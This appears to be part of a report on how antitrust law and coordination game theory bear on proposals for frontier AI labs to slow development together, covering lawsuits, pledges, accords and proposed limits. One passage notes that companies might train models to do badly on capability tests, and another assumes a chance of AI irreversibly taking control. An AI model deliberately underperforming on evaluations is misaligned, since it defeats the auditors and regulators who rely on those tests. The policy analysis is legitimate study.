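In 1993, the Court of Justice took a lenient view of price announcements by wood pulp producers. The producers announced their prices to customers every quarter, often within days of each other, and the trade press reported them. The Court held that the announcements didn't in themselves amount to a concerted practice, because a producer that announced a price still couldn't be sure what the others would do. Customers had also asked for early notice to plan their costs.

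The Commission was more concerned about container shipping, where carriers had been announcing intended price rises weeks ahead without committing to them. Such an announcement is of little use to customers, but it lets a carrier find out whether its rivals will follow before it risks losing business. In 2016 the carriers promised to stop, without admitting they had broken the law. Under the 2023 guidelines, a genuinely public announcement by one firm is generally lawful, but it can form part of a concerted practice, for example when competitors respond with announcements of their own.

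In the United States, even an unanswered proposal can be illegal under a different law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair methods of competition, which can apply even without an agreement. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. The FTC alleged that the company's chief executive had used a conference call with investors to tell its only major rival the terms on which Valassis would end a price war. The FTC objected to the proposal even though anyone could listen to the call.

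### What talk adds

Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, studied whether US airlines had used earnings calls to coordinate. They searched call transcripts for executives discussing "capacity discipline", or restraint in adding seats. They then checked whether fewer seats were offered on a route after all the large, long-established airlines serving it had used this language than at other times.

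The airlines offered about 2 per cent fewer seats when they had all discussed capacity discipline. The estimate was 2.0 per cent before 2010 and 1.9 per cent after. On a route with 10,000 seats a month, that is roughly one full aircraft.

Aryal and colleagues tested whether airlines were just telling investors about cuts they had already decided to make, perhaps because fuel had become expensive or demand had fallen. If so, one airline's statement should have predicted its own cuts whatever the others said. Instead, the reduction appeared only when all the established airlines on a route had talked about discipline. This is fairly good evidence against that explanation, though airlines that face the same conditions may start using the same phrases at the same time.

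Some of the remarks may have been meant to influence rivals. An executive at Alaska Airlines praised the "really good capacity discipline from other carriers on the West Coast". A speaker for American worried that being the only airline to cut capacity would leave it "at a further competitive disadvantage". But an airline has good reason to tell investors such things even if it has no such aim.

Laboratory markets avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides who can talk. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, set up markets with two, four, six or eight firms selling the same product. Participants set prices over many rounds, and in some rounds they could first send each other written messages. Talking raised profits whatever the number of firms, but most in markets of intermediate size. Two firms can often keep prices high without talking, so they gain less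 from it, while a large group has trouble keeping prices high even when it can talk.

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, point out that firms have less reason to risk an illegal agreement in the markets where silent collusion is easiest. So a competition authority that looks for cartels only in the most concentrated industries may miss many of them.

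According to a summary by Normann (2012), participants in the 2012 experiment also kept colluding after the experimenters switched the messages off. Their messages had apparently set a precedent that they could follow without further talk, much as Lewis's campers kept to their directions after forgetting their agreement. Prices may therefore stay where they were even after a court forbids further meetings.

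Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that prices rose only slightly when firms shared verifiable information about past conduct, but substantially when they exchanged unverifiable statements about future conduct. This fits the stag-hunt experiments, in which promises worked best when speakers made them before choosing what to do.

Talk is free in most of these experiments, but it can be very expensive for real firms. American plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If an agreement earns a firm $6 million at its customers' expense, and the firm would owe $18 million if caught, the agreement is unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeds one-third. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* reports that participants in an experiment were significantly less likely to discuss price-fixing openly when they could be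 fined, and that prices were lower on average when their messages were less explicit. The functional claim is therefore false for the firms in these markets, because talk makes them better at colluding, and the penalties work partly by making them talk less clearly.

### A joint pause as a limit on output

AI companies that want to slow down together face the same law, even though their stated aim is safety. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause its most advanced work if its main competitors verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026) asks in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* whether American law would allow such an agreement.

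The answer may depend on which of two tests a court uses. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few types, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among them. A court could easily see a pause as an agreement of this kind, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* treats the choice of test as decisive.

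Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Form of the scheme | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | More defensible than a direct agreement, but one firm's failed test still limits another firm's output |
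| The developers agree with each other to pause | High risk, possibly illegal per se |

To trust each other to pause, developers need commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but these are also the best evidence of an agreement. If each developer would gain by continuing regardless of what the others did, talk alone wouldn't stop it, and only a pause with these safeguards, the legally riskiest kind, would work. If each would prefer to pause as long as the others did, separate public statements might be enough. Felstead thinks a pause by one company would achieve little, and notes that no laboratory paused after a 2023 open letter asked all of them to.

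Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't argue that their industry was an exception.

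### The case that it is lawful

Other lawyers think existing law leaves room for some agreements. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that he relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to limit competition when a legitimate joint project requires it. For instance, two companies that develop a shared safety test might agree not to release a model until it passes.

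On this view, the developers' choice of words matters a lot. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks they have limited their options by speaking of a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. This advice is useful, but a court would presumably also look at what the companies did. If they had privately agreed on the dates, calling the agreement a safety protocol wouldn't help them much.

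The engineers' case may also be less damaging than it looks. The association banned competitive bidding for every job, dangerous or not, while a pause could be limited to models that had failed a particular test. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient towards such a pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court testing that argument.

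European law is more explicit about benefits. Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies would have to prove all four. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines several forms of cooperation on AI under these rules and proposes ways to reduce the conflicts it finds.

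The Commission has fined competitors for agreeing to limit technical progress. German carmakers had worked together on systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, then agreed not to clean it more thoroughly than the law required. Clubic reports that the fines came to about a billion dollars. AI developers could reply that they would be agreeing to do more for the public, not less as the carmakers did. But the case shows that firms can cooperate lawfully on a technology and still break the law by agreeing how far to take it.

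### The subscribers' lawsuit

An American court may soon have to consider some of these arguments. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. They say most of the coordination happened in public on a single day, 12 September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

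The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or even an exemption. (The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961.) But they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

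This is a harder case than *Twombly* in one respect, because the plaintiffs can point to several executives answering one proposal within hours. But agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to do something. The companies can argue that nobody named a date or a limit, and that each had its own reasons for caution after that summer's security incidents. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which could suggest that slowing down made sense only if the laboratories did it together. But the statement also asked for government support, which the companies could call lobbying.

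The court hasn't settled any of this. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling was procedural and didn't address whether an agreement existed.

### Exemptions and official guidance

Companies currently have little official guidance. The blog post *The "Safety" Cartel* recounts that the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them for explicit protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics suggested that companies may be holding back for legal reasons, citing a 2025 joint evaluation in which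 OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released.

The companies disagree about how much protection they need. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work could start without one. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

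Calls for AI antitrust exemptions have met a lot of resistance. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules behind a waiver. His concern is reasonable, because a limit that seems natural to the largest developers may be one their smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

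Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and referred to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. In that statement, the agencies told companies they could generally share technical information about threats. The statement didn't cover agreements about output or release dates, so it would help two laboratories warn each other about a dangerous capability but not agree to stop training for six months.

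Some of the dispute probably comes from people using "safety cooperation" for both of these things. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts asked about agreements to slow or coordinate releases opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, didn't want agencies to weigh safety against competition at all.

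A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. Just Security notes that a reply often takes months, which is too slow for urgent work. Even a favourable reply wouldn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, since companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. Each developer would also know when the others had to stop, but he sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.

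## Public proposals for a common limit or pace in AI development

Without a law of that kind, AI developers can slow down together only if each chooses to. In 2026, many of their executives and employees said publicly that the industry should slow down, or should at least be able to. Whether such statements can change anything depends on which game the developers are playing.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

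Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. A lone cooperator also does badly in a stag hunt, but the games differ when a developer is sure the others have slowed down. It would then slow down too in a stag hunt, but race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma.

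Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Companies are therefore tempted to race ahead, since one that kept working while its rivals paused for six months could gain a clear lead.

The argument for treating AI development as a stag hunt is that racing may also endanger the company that races. In a made-up example, two developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both slow down, 20 per cent if one races and 23 per cent if both race. A developer that races alone gains 10 from its lead, and the other loses 10. The table shows a developer's average payoff, first with these probabilities and then with probabilities a tenth as large.

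| Developer's choice | High risk, rival slows | High risk, rival races | Low risk, rival slows | Low risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | −5 | −30 | −0.5 | −12 |
| Race | −10 | −23 | 8 | −2.3 |

With the high risk, this is a stag hunt. A developer does better by slowing down if its rival does too, but if the rival races, slowing down adds little safety and gives up a lot. Slowing down is worthwhile if there is at least a 7/12 chance (about 58 per cent) that the rival will do the same. With the low risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both slowed down.

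Two executives who agree about everything except the size of the danger can be playing different games, and neither can observe the other's estimate. An executive who thinks the danger is small and plans to race would still like everyone else to slow down, so he too has a reason to speak in favour of slowing down, as in Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt.

The answer also depends on the size of the slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. This is close to the question that separates the two games. Thezvi presumes that Amodei would still oppose such a pause, since his reasons include AI's benefits as well as the fear of rivals. If that's right, an indefinite pause isn't the stag for Anthropic, though a milder slowdown might be.

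### What the developers' conduct shows

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is good evidence that Anthropic thinks slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage. But slowing down alone is a disadvantage in both games, and the policy doesn't show what the company would do if its competitors had already stopped. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if its main competitors verifiably did so. That statement points to a stag hunt, but it was also cheap talk.

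The releases that autumn don't settle which game the companies are playing either, because players who distrust each other race in a stag hunt too. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Anthropic's campaign for a slower pace, lists several. Ten days after Amodei called for slower progress in September, Anthropic released a new model, and OpenAI unveiled one minutes later. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November.

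In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). This is harder to explain, because in either game a developer that expects its rivals to race does better by racing. Perhaps the delay set Anthropic back less than Amodei suggested when he called it "very substantial", or its benefits may have made up for the setback. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in October, describing it as protection against theft of the model. Some critics thought the company had missed its schedule and was presenting this as restraint.

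A rival that delayed its own training in response would be much better evidence of a stag hunt than any number of supportive posts.

### Turning a dilemma into a stag hunt

If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by exceeding a common limit, so making one limit more conspicuous won't help until they change the payoffs.

Suppose that two developers play Myerson's dilemma, in which each gets 3 if both show restraint, but a developer that races alone gets 5. Suppose also that a contract takes 3 from any developer that races while the other slows down.

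| Dilemma with a penalty | Developer 2: slow down | Developer 2: race |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1: slow down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer 1: race | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other developer slows down with probability *q*, slowing down brings 3*q* on average and racing brings 2. Slowing down is at least as good when *q* ≥ 2/3, the same threshold as in Myerson's stag hunt. The penalty makes both slowing down an equilibrium, so what the developers say to each other can now affect the outcome. Both racing is still an equilibrium too, so the penalty doesn't guarantee a slowdown. A law that took 3 from every developer that raced, whatever the others did, would make slowing down the better choice in every case, so the developers wouldn't need to coordinate.

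A penalty works only if somebody notices the cheating. If a developer that cheats has a chance *d* of being caught and faces a penalty *F*, the expected penalty *dF* has to exceed the 2 that it gains by racing alone. A penalty of 3 is enough only if the chance of being caught is above two-thirds, while a penalty of 8 is enough if the chance is above one quarter.

Verification can help even if nobody can impose a penalty, because rivals who discover cheating can start racing again. Suppose the developers agree to slow down for 12 months and the payoffs come monthly. A cheat gains 2 in every month before the others find out, then loses 1 in every month that remains. After *t* months of undetected racing, it has come out ahead if

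2*t* > 12 − *t*, that is, if *t* > 4.

Inspectors who would discover cheating within four months could therefore deter a developer from racing at the start, but not in the last month, when it would have no further cooperation to lose. Myerson notes that ending a long series of prisoner's dilemmas with a stag hunt can deter cheating throughout the series, as it does after a single dilemma. For AI developers, the stag hunt would have to be some later cooperation that they all valued, such as warning each other about attacks.

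### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and the number of signatures soon passed 1,200. The signatories said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development.

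The letter was a public event of the kind Chwe describes. An engineer at Google who privately worried about the pace now knew that hundreds of people at rival companies worried too, and that they knew about each other. But the signatories didn't name a pace. The Decoder reports that they called for neither a stop nor a pause, and that they disagreed among themselves. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi writes that they were asking for ways to coordinate later, not for a change of speed now. The letter contained no promise about what any company would do, so no company could comply with or violate it.

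Fortune (2026) calls the letter's wording "notably careful and slightly vague", which probably helped to attract signatures. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. A letter specifying a six-month pause might have lost the support of either Altman or Gao.

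An earlier letter shows the opposite choice. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called in March 2023 for an immediate six-month pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. Everybody in the field knew GPT-4, and there was only one, so the limit had both of Schelling's marks of a focal point. No laboratory paused. Developers could guess from the limit where others might stop, but they had little reason to expect them to do so.

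The phrase "pace the frontier" did become focal in July 2026. Amodei used it as the title of his September essay, and Altman repeated it when he agreed. But people adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, takes it to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed. Amodei means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. Musk, whose company xAI also develops large models, thought research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

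### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
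3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei did not specify the limits in the second step, and wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, for the legal reasons Felstead discusses.

Altman replied the same day. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

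This exchange created a focal point for one practice. Companies could have arranged outside reviews in many ways and had no particular reason to expect each other to choose this one. Amodei named a single arrangement in a widely read essay and adopted it himself, so Altman could match it by repeating a few words. The letter R became the obvious choice in Schelling's half-spoken game in much the same way, because somebody had proposed it.

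The replies established much less about the rest of the plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed all of it. Musk's reply committed xAI to nothing specific, so nobody could later accuse the company of breaking a commitment.

Amodei argues that the evaluators make later promises checkable, and he cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators themselves set no limit on anyone's speed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as expecting voluntary standards to work better once evaluators are permanently in place. In the monthly example, they would shorten the time a cheater could race unnoticed.

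A company has reasons both to keep this pledge and to break it. If its rivals believe that evaluators can see what it does, they may trust its other promises, and breaking a public pledge would be embarrassing. But evaluators can also see trade secrets and report awkward facts. The pledge is probably self-committing for a company that really wants a common slowdown. It isn't self-signalling, because a company that planned to give evaluators very little access would also want its rivals to believe the pledge.

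The term "employee-like" leaves room for this. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Thezvi acknowledges that the companies are letting evaluators in, but thinks they are withholding some of the access they promised in order to protect their intellectual property. It's easy to verify that a company has evaluators, but much harder for a rival to verify how much those evaluators can see.

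Outside scrutiny can also reveal that a company is speeding up. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR thought most informative. Even though the scrutiny worked, a competitor who read this would have less reason to expect Anthropic to slow down.

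### A dissenter and an accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, instead told the laboratories to police themselves without anyone's permission and without a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. His position matters even to developers that disagree with him, because one company's public reluctance could be enough to keep the others from slowing down. Suppose a slowdown works only if Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all take part, and each would join if it were at least two-thirds sure that the other four would. If their decisions are independent, each company has to be about 90 per cent likely to slow down, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

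On 29 September, Zuckerberg and the leaders of the other four companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. Each company promised to do four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't break into other systems;
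- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

The accord was announced very publicly, and every major American developer could see the others sign, but it doesn't mention a common pace. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to what Zuckerberg had been asking for, and he called the accord "a significant positive step".

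In a mixed-motive game, players often settle on whatever all of them can accept, which here was a set of controls inside each company. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", so an agreement about pace was never likely to come from the White House. The accord could still make one easier to reach later, because outside auditors are a form of verification. How much they help will depend on whether companies can compare the auditors' findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Outsiders can check that a company has an auditor and a board committee, but not whether its controls are "robust", a word the accord leaves undefined.

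### From a pledge to a speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. He again rejected a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

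The speed limit is his most specific proposal on pace. After training a new model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, with an exception for safety work. An outsider would have trouble checking that rule, but an evaluator with access to the company's records could see when a model started doing research.

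Amodei was now proposing a law rather than relying on rivals to follow a suggestion. Companies that broke the law would be penalised, and each would know what the others had to do. His opponents therefore argued less about whether companies would comply than about who would benefit. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objected that large companies would write rules only they could afford to follow, and that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials in charge.

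Others wanted a stricter limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar responded to the essay by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that an earlier call to prohibit superintelligence had attracted more than 50,000 signatures.

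Chinese developers had heard the proposals, but an American law wouldn't bind them. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. American developers who expect Chinese ones to race regardless may be unable to reach the good equilibrium of a stag hunt, even if they trust each other completely.

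How much this matters depends on how far ahead the American companies are. Amodei estimates that their models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, American developers risk less by slowing down first, though this wouldn't protect them against a Chinese company that could make the next advance without copying anyone.

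### Where a common line could go

A common pace requires everyone to expect the same limit. Proposals for a waiting period show how difficult this is, even among people who favor one.

| Proposal | Wait before a new model may help build others |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule for itself | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, with possible extensions |
| AI Futures Project's suggestion | Perhaps 9 months |

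A wait of 60 days is no more natural a choice than one of 75, and nine months is no more natural than eight. Two companies that both wanted a wait would have no good way to guess which length the other would choose, and a company that preferred a shorter one could always ask to cut another week. Negotiators would have no answer to Schelling's question, "If not here, where?", until somebody with authority picked a number.

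Limits on computing power have the same weakness. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, the forum essay that introduced "Schelling policies", considers a ban on training any model with more than a certain number of calculations. It raises the question of why people should settle on that number and not another, and concludes that the policy can't be a Schelling point until the number itself is a Schelling point.

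Proposed limits on the computing power used to train a model are usually powers of ten, as were nearly all the answers to Schelling's money puzzle. Legislation can also set a precedent. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ calculations as a threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. Both numbers now stand out, so neither is the single obvious choice. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it isn't what people are worried about, and developers who improve their methods can train a more dangerous model with the same amount.

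The AI Futures Project proposes instead to regulate how companies divide up their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of it to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group thinks auditors could enforce such shares without having to judge how dangerous a model is. It also points out that a government couldn't easily use them to single out a company it disliked. But the only share that stands out is 100 per cent for customers, which would amount to a pause. The group suggests starting with a temporary pause because it is simple, then moving to better measures that take longer to prepare.

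A limit on capability would be closer to the actual danger, but it needs a measure that everybody accepts and that companies can't easily manipulate. The AI Futures Project suggests an existing index that combines many tests, but warns that companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. It thinks auditors could probably detect this.

People may find it easier to converge on a difference in kind than on a score. Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. Zero involvement is a natural place to draw a line, like Schelling's line between nuclear and conventional weapons. A company could blur that line by having one employee approve whatever the model proposed.

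The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that caps risk itself, because a company could then advance quickly whenever it was safe to do so. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1 per cent a month. One per cent is a round figure, like the one for UNRRA, but three companies at that limit would together reach a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The group chose the figure as an example, assuming a 75 per cent chance of AI taking control irreversibly if nobody slowed down. A developer would have trouble telling whether a rival was complying, because two honest assessors could reach very different estimates.

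The limits that are easiest to expect and check aren't the ones the AI Futures Project thinks would reduce the danger most. Fixed shares of computing power, for example, would provide most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but the group thinks time is more valuable later. Developers may still do better with a crude limit that everyone keeps to than with a subtle one that each interprets for itself.

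Developers could also avoid choosing a number by promising to match each other. A promise to "slow down if the others do" is easy to understand and doesn't require anyone to slow down alone. But two developers can both keep this promise and go on racing, because each is waiting for the other. OpenAI could match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators because Anthropic had already made it. For a slowdown, one developer would have to go first, or they would all need a shared signal to start. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a failed test for dangerous capabilities, which would serve as a signal in the same way as the hour set for Swedish drivers to change sides of the road.

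### How researchers use the idea

In online forum writing on AI policy, the essay on Schelling policies argues that anyone who wants to coordinate a large number of people "get[s] about five words". People distort a message as they pass it on, some by accident and some because they want exceptions for themselves. If the original was simple, listeners can work out what it was and correct the errors.

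The essay's main example is "Shut it all down", the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on AI systems smarter than humans. According to the essay, adding "if we see evidence of deception" would weaken the slogan because everyone could interpret the condition to suit themselves. This is a plausible account of how campaigns stay united, but it offers little evidence about whether the developers themselves would stop. The 2023 letter suggests a simple demand isn't enough.

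Another of its examples, "We must beat China", shows how talk can create the situation it describes. The more Americans adopt the slogan, the more reason the Chinese government has to treat advanced AI as a threat and to race, which makes the slogan look right. The essay predicts this effect but doesn't measure it. In this report's terms, a public campaign for racing lowers each side's estimate of the chance that the other will slow down. If that estimate falls below the threshold in a stag hunt, both sides race, even if neither wanted to at first.

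Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, describe the movement as a Schelling point for ambitious people who share its aims. Such people are rare and widely scattered, so each of them gains by going where the others go. These members compare the movement to Silicon Valley, where programmers and investors put up with high rents to be near one another.

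Open promotion helps here, since nobody can go to a meeting place they have never heard of. But a movement that becomes famous for jobs and funding will attract people who want only those. Promotion also can't remove disagreements about the location. Some members think one strong centre would be better than several weaker ones in places such as Berkeley, Oxford, London and Berlin, and those who live in the San Francisco Bay Area tend to think the centre should be there.

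Promoting a particular limit on AI can divide the people who want some limit if they treat the proposals as rivals. Suppose 70 per cent of legislators want one: 30 per cent want a ban on superintelligence, 25 per cent a waiting period and 15 per cent a cap on computing power. If each group votes only for its own proposal, none comes close to a majority. If the supporters of a ban also vote for the waiting period, the waiting period gets 55 per cent.

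Real supporters have reacted in both ways. Thezvi considers Anthropic's approach to safety badly inadequate but still backs several of Amodei's proposals, and agrees with him that federal law should leave states free to go further. Casar answered the same essay by promoting his ban. The two measures are compatible, since a country could ban superintelligence and also impose a waiting period on weaker systems. Waiting periods of 60 days and nine months conflict much more, because a law can set only one minimum.

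The forum essay ends by inviting readers to find more Schelling policies, which could make this problem worse. One commenter suggested "AI summer", a pause in basic research while people enjoy the benefits of existing systems. Another doubted that anybody can create a focal point on purpose, arguing that ideas usually spread first and people then coordinate around them without much thought. The pledge on embedded evaluators is a counterexample, since Anthropic proposed it deliberately and OpenAI, its main rival, adopted it within a day. But Amodei was asking for something Anthropic had already agreed to do, that OpenAI could copy without falling behind, and that didn't require either company to slow down.
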